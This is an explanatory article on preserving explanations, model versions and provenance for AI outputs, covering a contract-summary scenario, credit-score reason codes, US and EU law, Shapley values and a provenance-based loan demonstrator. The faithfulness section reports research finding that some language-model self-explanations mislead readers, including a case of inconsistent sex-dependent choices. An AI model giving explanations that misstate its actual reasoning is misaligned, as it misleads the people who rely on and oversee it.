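# Keeping explanations, model versions and provenance attached to AI outputs

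## What travels with an AI output and what gets lost

AI systems produce credit scores, summaries, images, diagnoses and computer code that people often rely on far from the system that made them. Here, an output is anything an AI system produces that someone else then uses. It crosses a system boundary when it passes from one tool, company or legal responsibility to another, and reaches its point of use when a person or program relies on it. Someone at the point of use may need to know why the system produced the output, which model version did so, and what sources and steps went into it. Engineers, regulators and standards bodies have developed several ways to keep this information with an output, but ordinary copying and editing defeat many of them.

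### A contract summary, one year on

In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a hotel chain uploads a laundry contract to a contract-review tool and gets back a one-page summary. One sentence gives the notice period for ending the contract as 30 days. The tool's vendor rents the language model from another company and adds its own instructions. The manager can see the file name, the time, and a link from each sentence to the clause it is based on, but not the vendor's instructions or the exact model. The settings page shows only an alias, a model name (often ending in "latest") that the model's provider can redirect to a new version.

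She copies the summary into an email to the chain's lawyer. The email loses the links to the clauses, the file name, the time and the name of the tool, unless she types them in. She also shortens two sentences, and nothing in the email shows which words are hers and which are the machine's. The lawyer's assistant then pastes the text into a case file without the email's sender and date, and the case software stamps the note with the assistant's name and that day's date. This is arguably worse than losing the details, since the note now has an incorrect record of its origin.

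A year later the chain gives 30 days' notice, and the laundry company replies that an amendment had raised the period to 90. The manager may not have uploaded the amendment, the model may have missed it, or the manager may have introduced the mistake when she shortened the text. The lawyer runs both documents through the tool again and gets 90 days, but this is weak evidence of what the model produced the first time, because the alias now points to a newer model and the vendor has rewritten its instructions. The vendor deleted its log of the original request after six months.

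*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case at a bank. A customer follows a mortgage assistant's guidance, and underwriters later find the product unsuitable. Months after the conversation, the bank has to establish which model version was serving customers, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved it. According to the paper, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many organisations.

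### Explanation, model version and provenance

An explanation states why a system produced a particular output. A model version is one fixed set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and settings, whereas a product name may refer to different versions over time. Provenance is a record of an output's sources, the steps that produced it and who was responsible. The W3C PROV data model gives software developers a standard vocabulary for these records.

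Having one of the three does not supply the others. If the lawyer had full provenance, she could see whether the amendment was among the uploaded files and whether the manager had edited the sentence about notice. If the amendment was there and the manager had not edited the sentence, the lawyer still would not know why the summary was wrong. With only the model version, she could ask the provider to rerun it but would not know what input to use. An explanation such as "the notice period comes from clause 14" could be correct even if nobody had uploaded the amendment. Explanations also need context of their own. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that serves explanations, points out that an auditor has to reconstruct which model, data and configuration produced each one.

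Many people use "explanation" more broadly than this. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes explanations of how an organisation governs its AI system (process-based) from explanations of a particular decision (outcome-based). Of the six types it lists, the rationale type matches the narrow definition above, while the data and responsibility types overlap heavily with provenance. An explanation written for one audience may also be useless to another. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know the purpose of the manoeuvre, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

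### Documents about models, records about outputs

Much of what AI companies publish describes a model in general. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model and covers its developer, date, version, intended uses, test data and performance across different groups of people. A system card does the same for the larger product around a model, including its filters, connected tools and safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that publish them. The documents have grown much longer since 2018. One Anthropic card runs to 319 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*.

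The hotel's lawyer could read all 319 pages without learning whether that model wrote her summary. She needs a record of that one output, with the time of the request, the input files, the model version and settings, the vendor's instructions, the output text and any later edits. Ojewale and colleagues call model and system cards "curated and static" because developers compile them for a particular release. They propose an audit trail instead, a time-ordered record that shows any tampering and links technical events to the approvals behind them.

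The version identifier links the two kinds of document. Mitchell and colleagues included it partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right version, and a lawyer who had it could at least find the right card. She would have to be careful with names, though, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model, with different safeguards. Cards can also change after publication, as when Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because several figures had the name Mythos instead of Fable.

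### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the vendor's tool had also printed a sentence of reasoning under the summary, and the lawyer recovered it. She would want it to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the output, but it might only be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two. Their example is a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which produces sentences that read well but may have no connection to how the model works. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination if a judge takes it for the real reasoning behind a prediction of reoffending.

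Readers cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer by judging the explanation's quality, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor does it prove an explanation is accurate if users make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would still learn nothing from them about how the system reached its answers.

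They asked for a measure of degree in place of a yes or no. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply one for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the score is

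$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

A score of 100% means that the explanations removed every error, 0% means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they misled. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations do contain information. But 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

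Researchers disagree about how far to trust such results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, and that a model generates these explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, which is evidence against the second claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the question as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues also used two-way choices about short profiles, and a summary of a long contract leaves far more room for error. The lawyer would do well to check a recovered explanation against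 the contract before relying on it.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A recovered record helps only if the reader can show that it belongs to this output and no other. This link is called the binding, and it relies mainly on two cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns any file, whether a sentence or a film, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always yields the same string, but changing "30" to "90" in the summary would yield a different one. If the vendor had stored the summary's hash on the first day, the lawyer could check whether the hash of her own copy matches it.

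If a record is protected only by a hash, a forger can alter the summary, compute a new hash and replace both. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The vendor keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend recording hashes or signatures at several points as data moves between organisations, so that auditors can check for tampering.

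Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether a record is true. If the vendor's software logged the wrong model version and then signed the log, the signature would still pass the check. Hashes also change with even trivial edits, such as an email program turning straight quotation marks into curly ones. A mismatch doesn't show whether the text was forged or just reformatted.

### Four ways to keep a record with an output

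The first way is to put the record inside the content. A watermark is a pattern in the text, image or sound that a detector can find. It can survive copying and pasting, but paraphrasing or translating text can destroy it, as can heavily editing an image. A short passage may be too small to hold a detectable pattern. A watermark can also hold little detail, so it may identify which company's system made the content but not its sources.

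Attached metadata can hold far more information. It is stored in the same file as the content, but the reader doesn't see or hear it. Content Credentials, the signed origin records on some images, are an example. The metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot, copies the text or saves the file with software that drops the extra fields.

A third option is to attach only an identifier or a web address that links to the full record on a server. The link fails if someone removes it from the output, if the server's owner deletes the record or goes out of business, or if the reader doesn't have permission to open the record.

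Finally, a system can write to a separate log and add nothing to the output. Copying the output cannot damage the log, but nothing in the copy links back to it. An investigator has to match the two by time, user or hash before the log's owner deletes it. Route receipts, which record the model version that answered a request, have the same problem once somebody passes on the answer without the receipt.

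The hotel's tool relied on the last two methods. Pasting the output into an email removed the links to the clauses, and the vendor deleted the log under its six-month rule. Designers can combine methods so that one survives when another fails. For instance, a watermark can hold the identifier of a stored record.

### How far along the chain anyone can see

Binding can attach only information that somebody recorded, and when several companies contribute to an output, no one may hold the whole record. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of the chain. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. The provider, which supplies an AI system, cannot foresee all the uses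 its customers will find for it, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, usually lacks information about training and testing. The chain can also change from one request to the next. For example, when one company's service detects a face in a video, the software may then call a second company's service to identify it.

A firm that does not know who will later ask it for an account does not know what records to keep, or in what form. Cobbe and colleagues find model cards and similar documents of limited help, because each describes one point in the chain and the missing information is about how those points connect.

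System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types, are one example. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one. The hotel's vendor could therefore hand over all its own instructions and still leave out others that shaped the summary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that suppliers fail to pass on what they know about risks most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's.

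Outsiders see little more. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 linked organisations. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so the search could easily have missed an arrangement like the one between the hotel's vendor and its model supplier.

An obvious remedy is for each supplier to explain its own part and pass the explanation on. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, worked out what happens then. In their model, each company estimates how strongly each input moves its own model's result, and the last company combines the estimates by the chain rule of calculus, multiplying along the chain and adding across suppliers. Every estimate contains some random error, and multiplication compounds it. For a single line of $d$ models, the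 expected squared error $E$ obeys

$$E_{\text{last}} \le C^{\,d-1}E_{\text{first}} + K\left(1 + C + \dots + C^{\,d-2}\right)$$

where $C$ and $K$ are constants. When $C$ is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Simulations with small neural networks pointed the same way: as the researchers added steps, or more suppliers at each step, the combined explanation drifted further from the one they computed with access to the whole system. A job applicant who followed the combined explanation to reverse a rejection would have had to change more than necessary.

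The data were synthetic. A company at the end of a real chain could avoid the problem by probing its suppliers' models directly, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, so Hopkins and colleagues assume that few companies would pay for it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest other ways to widen the horizon, such as tracking data flows between companies and requiring providers to check who their customers are, but they do not expect any of these to overcome the horizon easily.

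### Four questions

Credit scores, hospital predictions, images and the actions of AI agents differ in almost every technical detail, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. What does anyone record about the output?
2. What binds that record to the output?
3. What disappears at the system boundary?
4. What can the final reader do with what remains?

The last question is easy to neglect because the people who design records seldom meet the people who need them. The hotel's lawyer can still see that the sentence is wrong by comparing her paragraph with the contract and the amendment. But she can't tell from this whether to complain to the vendor or speak to the purchasing manager.

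## Reasons passed from a credit scoring company to a lender and an applicant

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, so lenders have been sending explanations to people who had no part in the decision for about fifty years.

Before deciding on an application, a lender usually buys a report from one of three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep files on people's debts and payments. The report often comes with a credit score. A scoring company such as FICO or VantageScore designs the formula for the score. The bureau runs the formula on the applicant's file and returns the score with four or five reason codes, each standing for a factor that lowered it. The lender considers these along with other information, such as the applicant's income, then makes its decision and sends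 the applicant a letter. The applicant may never have heard of the company that designed the formula.

### Two lists of reasons in one letter

Two federal laws govern that letter. ECOA and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require the lender to state the principal reasons for its decision, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), in its section *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, requires the lender to disclose the score it used and the key factors that lowered it. Another section, *Disclosures to consumers*, requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect and limits them to four, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the applicant's file).

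The list of key factors behind a credit score and the list of reasons for refusing credit can't replace each other. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that discloses only the key factors has not met its duty under ECOA, because the decision may have depended on something the score didn't cover. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a closer look, the reasons must come from both stages.

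One of the CFPB's sample letters, *Sample Form C-3* (2022), first lists the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants", such as type of occupation, and further down gives the credit score and its key factors. It has spaces for the score, its date and the range of possible scores, but none for the name or version of the scoring model. According to *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* on FICO's consumer website, myFICO, such letters generally do name the model. They need to name it because FICO (2015) counted 19 versions of its score that together made up about 95% of its sales. An applicant whose letter follows the sample form could look up her score elsewhere, find a different number with different reasons, and not realise that it came from another version.

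The reasons can also be very short. According to the CFPB, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant has to guess that hers was too short.

### One code, several meanings

A reason code means nothing without the table that translates it, and the three bureaus do not share one table. The list that FICO (2025) provides for lenders includes these entries for its main scores:

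| Code | TransUnion | Equifax and Experian |
|---|---|---|
| 03 | Loan balances too high a proportion of the original loans | Too few bank revolving accounts |
| 04 | Lack of recent instalment loan information | Too many bank revolving accounts |
| 19 | Date of last inquiry too recent | Too few accounts currently paid as agreed |

A revolving account, such as a credit card, lets the customer borrow repeatedly up to a limit. Suppose a lender's software receives code 04 from TransUnion but looks it up in the Equifax column. An applicant with no recent instalment loan would read that he has too many cards, and might close some. A digital signature on TransUnion's message would not reveal the mistake, because the code arrived exactly as TransUnion sent it.

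Codes also differ between scoring companies. At VantageScore, which the three bureaus own, code 13 means that the newest account is too new, but on FICO's list it means that too little time has passed since a missed payment, or that the time is unknown. VantageScore's lookup page therefore requires visitors to choose a model before they search for a code. TransUnion also issues a new master table every quarter. FICO has shown that a common table is possible, because its NG scores use one set of codes for all three bureaus, including F7 for missing instalment loan information and T2 for too many bank revolving accounts.

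Translating the codes into English loses more information. VantageScore puts the length of a reason statement at 77 characters and admits that the statements sometimes raise more questions than they answer (*New website helps consumers crack reason codes*, 2020). Its research found that even lenders were sometimes baffled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New website may help explain reasons for low credit score* (2014). One event can also produce several reasons, which a reader could easily mistake for separate problems. myFICO gives the example of a missed payment, which can trigger separate codes for how recent it was, how severe it was and how many accounts it affected.

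### Perfect scores and average applicants

Even with the right table, the order of the codes depends on a choice that the codes don't show. Consider an invented applicant whose score has four parts:

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Below maximum | Average | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 30 below |
| Credit use | 20 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 25 below |
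| Account age | 30 | 40 | 10 | 28 | 2 above |
| Inquiries | 15 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 2 below |

Her main problem is credit use (the share of her available credit that she has borrowed) when measured against the maximum, but payment history when measured against the average applicant. Account age is the third reason on the first measure but is not a reason on the second, because she does better than average on it.

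Both orders are correct, but a code sent without its baseline is ambiguous, and the scoring company and the lender tend to use different baselines. VantageScore ranks its codes by the points an applicant lost from a perfect score, so even people with excellent scores receive codes. The CFPB's interpretation describes two ways for a lender to choose its reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, but ranking from the maximum does not do so here. Our applicant's letter could properly put payment history first in one list and credit use first in the other, without explaining why.

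The two averages can also produce different main reasons. If people who only just passed averaged 75 points for payment history and 40 for credit use, the applicant would be 15 points below them on payment history and 20 below on credit use, so credit use would again be the main reason. The lender could prevent most of this confusion by printing the baseline and the points beside each reason, but Regulation B does not require this.

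An applicant who goes back to the bureau can check the data used to calculate her score, but not the calculation. The sample letter tells her she can get a free copy of her report from the bureau, and she can dispute any errors in it, but the letter also says that the bureau cannot explain the refusal. If another company developed the score, the FCRA does not require the bureau to explain the score, only to give that company's name and contact details. The bureau doesn't have to keep the score on file either.

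### Two withdrawn circulars

Lenders have begun to replace points tables with machine-learning models, which makes the reasons for a decision harder to compute. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders cannot use a model so complex that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons do not match the real ones. For example, a lender whose model counted an applicant's profession against him could not tick a box about low income instead.

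The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, together with 65 other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It makes no specific complaint about either circular, but it says that many of the withdrawn documents went beyond the law, and it criticises one by name. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, is therefore slightly generous when it says, in its own entry on the notice, NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), that the CFPB did not question the conclusions of any of the documents. In 2026 the NCLC's page on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) still listed that circular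 as withdrawn.

The withdrawal did not change ECOA or Regulation B. Most of the 2022 circular quotes them and the official interpretation, which still requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". But the CFPB also announced that it would not prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and it left more of the enforcement to other federal agencies and the states.

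In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refused borrower's rights depend partly on how the lender obtained such a record, because the lender has to name the supplier if the record came in a consumer report. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it. Customers there will have a better record of the inputs, but it won't show which ones mattered.

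### Shapley values

Each factor in a points table adds its points regardless of the others, but in most machine-learning models the factors interact, so the points attributed to each can depend on which is counted first. Suppose a model deducts 10 points for a late payment alone, nothing for a high card balance alone, and 40 points for the two together. If the late payment is counted first, it accounts for 10 points and the balance for the other 30, but if the balance is counted first, the late payment accounts for all 40.

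The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order. Here the late payment gets 25 points and the balance 15. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used family of explanation methods on it, under the name SHAP. If a model uses a set $N$ of $n$ factors, and $v(S)$ is its result when only the factors in a subset $S$ are known, then the share of factor $i$ is

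$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change that factor $i$ makes when it joins the factors in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those factors come before $i$. The factors' shares always add up to the applicant's result minus the baseline result. For the points table above, with the average applicant as the baseline, the shares are −30, −25, +2 and −2. They total −55, the difference between her 125 points and the average of 180.

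The baseline problem therefore remains. A model can't run with a factor missing, so the software has to fill in values, either from applicants in general or only from applicants who resemble this one in the factors already known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that the second choice can give a share to a factor the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. This matters for a lender because under Regulation B the reasons may relate only to factors the system actually scored. For many models, the software also has to estimate the shares from a sample of subsets, because thirty factors have more than a billion subsets.

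### When explanation methods disagree

There are many alternatives to Shapley values. LIME, for example, makes small random changes to an applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Other methods measure how sharply the score would change if each factor changed slightly. These methods measure somewhat different things, so their results differ, but a lender has to choose one for the letter.

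Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They ran six methods on several kinds of data, including a set of German loan applications, and compared which factors each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each factor counted for or against the person. The methods often disagreed. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their own work and had no principled way to resolve it. Many picked the method they knew best or the result that matched their intuition.

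Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when a company and the person affected by its decision have opposing interests, the company can choose the method and settings that give the explanation most convenient for it. The applicant can't show that the choice was wrong, because there is no independent standard to compare it with. A lender could, for instance, avoid listing a factor that might prompt a discrimination complaint.

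Explanation methods can disagree without all being wrong, and some may be good enough for this purpose. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford, tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some of the tools reliably identified the factors that drove a decision, but quality varied, and no single tool was best at everything. A footnote in the withdrawn CFPB circular of 2022 similarly described these methods as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, which may be impossible for some models.

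In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposes avoiding the problem by using models simple enough to read directly, and disputes the common belief that they predict less well. This is attractive for credit, where the data consist of a modest number of well-understood factors. The reasons would at least come from the model itself, although the lender would still have to pick a baseline. Other researchers keep the existing model and build explanations from a recorded history of the decision.

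### Advice that a new model version breaks

Applicants read the reasons for a refusal partly as advice about what to change before they apply again. Even when the reasons describe the model with perfect accuracy, that advice can fail if the lender updates the model in the meantime.

Suppose a lender's first model approves anyone for whom three times income minus two times debt is at least 6, with both amounts in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 scores 5, and the lender refuses her. It tells her, correctly, that an income of about $33,400 would have been enough. She finds a better-paid job and comes back a year later with exactly that income. By then the lender has retrained the model, and version 2 multiplies income by 2.5 instead of 3. Her score is now 4.35, lower than on her first attempt. She would need an income of $40,000 with the same debts,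 or debts of no more than $11,750 with her new salary. Nobody had told her that paying down her debts was an option.

The change in weight need not reflect any change in the economy. Black, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, retrained neural networks after trivial changes, such as a different random starting point or the removal of one training example. This invalidated much of the advice from the original networks. Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, studied what happens when people ask a company to delete their data. In the worst case they found, deleting two people's records and updating the model invalidated up to 95% of the advice that common methods had produced. They had searched for the most damaging records to remove, so ordinary deletions should do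 far less harm.

One remedy is to give more cautious advice. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for changes that would still lead to approval under the worst model within a chosen range around the current one. In the example, an applicant with debts of $20,000 needs an income of $10/w$, in tens of thousands of dollars, where $w$ is the weight on income. A lender that expects $w$ to stay between 2.5 and 3 would advise her to aim for $40,000. This advice still works after the update, but if the model had stayed the same, her target would have been about $6,600 higher than necessary. The advice also fails if $w$ drops to 2.4, because she would then need about $41,700.

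*The Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Over Time* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) proposes changing the retraining instead. The lender adds the profiles it has recommended to applicants, labelled as approvals, when it retrains the model, so that the next version is more likely to accept people who followed its advice. The weakness is that nobody knows whether those people would have repaid their loans, so the new model would be trained on the old model's predictions as if they were actual outcomes.

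*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests a simpler remedy: a company could agree by contract to give the better outcome to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Some lenders would resist, particularly if they had updated the model because the old one approved too many people who later defaulted. A six-month promise would limit the lender's risk and give the applicant a deadline, which neither of the technical remedies can provide. Her letter would have to identify the exact model version, since an alias would point to version 2 by the time she reapplied.

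### The SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, the main dispute has been over which company owes the explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A scoring company could argue that it had made no decision because it had only supplied a score.

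A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the applicant would have to ask the lender, which generally does not know how the score was calculated, and the scoring company, which does know, would not have to explain it to her.

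The ruling places the duty on the company that holds the information, whereas the FCRA lets a bureau refer people to the score's developer. The duty applies only if the lender draws strongly on the score. A scoring company supplies many lenders and may not know how much weight each gives the score, and the applicant is unlikely to know either.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy the law by telling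 her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

This is the same kind of statement as the advice about an income of $33,400, and the Court's wording is about the past. It will always be true that version 1 would have approved that income. The statement misleads only when someone reads it as a forecast, which an applicant is very likely to do unless the letter gives the model version and warns her that the model may change.

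The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. The outcome seems sensible, since an authority can examine the weights without revealing them to competitors. But the process could be slow, and few people would pursue it over a phone contract.

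### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it divides the duty to explain between the credit scoring company (the provider) and the lender (the deployer). Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the lender can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Where applicable, these instructions cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

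Article 86 can apply to decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help an applicant who falls outside the SCHUFA ruling because her lender weighed the score against other evidence. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. How well the lender can explain the decision will depend heavily on what the provider passes on, and Article 13's instructions describe the system in general, much as a model card does. Neither article expressly requires the explanation to identify the model version that produced her score.

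Most of the duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has deferred them to December 2, 2027. Until then, a European lender that buys its scores may have to explain them without the instructions that Article 13 would require its supplier to provide.

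## Loan explanations generated from a recorded decision history

If a lender's software records each step of a decision, the lender can use that record to generate explanations later when they are requested. Researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton built an online demonstrator of this with help from the ICO. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, which took three months to build.

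The demonstrator's lender and applicants are fictitious. A machine-learning model estimates the probability of a charge-off, meaning that the lender gives up on getting its money back. The software approves the loan if the probability is 20% or less, refuses it if the probability is above 50%, and sends cases in between to a simulated loan officer.

### The graph of one refused loan

The records follow *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. A PROV record is a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. Each point is an entity, an activity or an agent. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a score or a decision. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. The table gives the main links, with examples from *Provenance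 for Loan Decision #1532*, the graph of a loan that the demonstrator refused in November 2025.

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| wasAttributedTo | An agent is responsible for an entity | FICO is responsible for the credit score |
| used | An activity took an entity as input | The officer's review used the application |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | Running the model produced a recommendation |
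| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another | The model's inputs came from the application, credit history and score |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent took part in an activity | The officer carried out the review |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent worked for another | The officer worked for the lender |

The applicant, a sales training manager with an income of $70,000, asked to borrow $12,000 over five years to consolidate debts. A credit agency supplied the credit history, and FICO supplied a score between 675 and 679. The software converted this information into a list of inputs for a model labelled pipeline/1, which put the probability of a charge-off at 44% and recommended approval. Because 44% falls in the middle band, the case went to an officer recorded as staff/112, who reviewed it under a 2019 policy and refused the loan.

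A second graph of the model's history shows that a data engineer selected the data and trained the model, and that a manager approved it. An auditor can therefore start from a loan refusal and follow the links back to the manager who approved the model.

The label pipeline/1 is weaker evidence of the model version than it looks, because it is not a hash of the model's weights. The graph that Huynh and colleagues print for a loan from July 2019 also names pipeline/1, but the machine's Python version went from 3.6.8 to 3.11.10 between the two loans. The graph would look the same if someone had also retrained the model in those six years.

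### Queries and sentence templates

Most applicants would find the full graph overwhelming, so for each question an applicant might ask, the researchers wrote a query, which selects the relevant part of the graph, and a sentence template with gaps for the results. Each query depends on tags that they had attached to certain points in the graph. For example, one tag marks the officer's review as an activity led by a human.

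If an applicant asks whether the decision was fully automated, the software searches the graph for a human decision, collects the people and data linked to it, and uses them to fill the gaps in the explanation. If an officer handled the case, the applicant reads that "the automated recommendation was reviewed by a credit officer (staff/112)", followed by a list of what the officer used. Otherwise, the applicant reads that the system approved the loan automatically. An auditor can query the model's graph in the same way to find that the model is 79.58% accurate and that "manager (staff/37) approved the company pipeline".

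In two workshops with ICO experts, Huynh and colleagues identified thirteen categories of explanation and built eight of them. They left out three on fairness and bias because experts do not agree on the definitions, and two on the lender's procedures and continuing checks because these depend on human work outside the software. The live demonstrator does let applicants run one fairness test, by changing their home ownership status, for instance from renting to owning, and seeing whether the model's result changes.

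### A refusal without a reason

The generated text covers which data the lender held, where they came from and whether a person took part. It does not explain why the lender refused the loan, because that is not one of the available questions. Krause (2022) overstates this in *Cracking the black box*, an article on the King's website, when he writes that the text explains why an applicant was rejected. A US lender could not send the text in place of the principal reasons that ECOA requires.

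Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a black box. In a later paper, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) reply that a lender could add SHAP or LIME results to the graph, so that a query could pick out the inputs that mattered. The lender would still have to choose between methods that give different results. But the graph could also record the lender's choice of method and baseline, which the reason codes in a refusal letter do not show.

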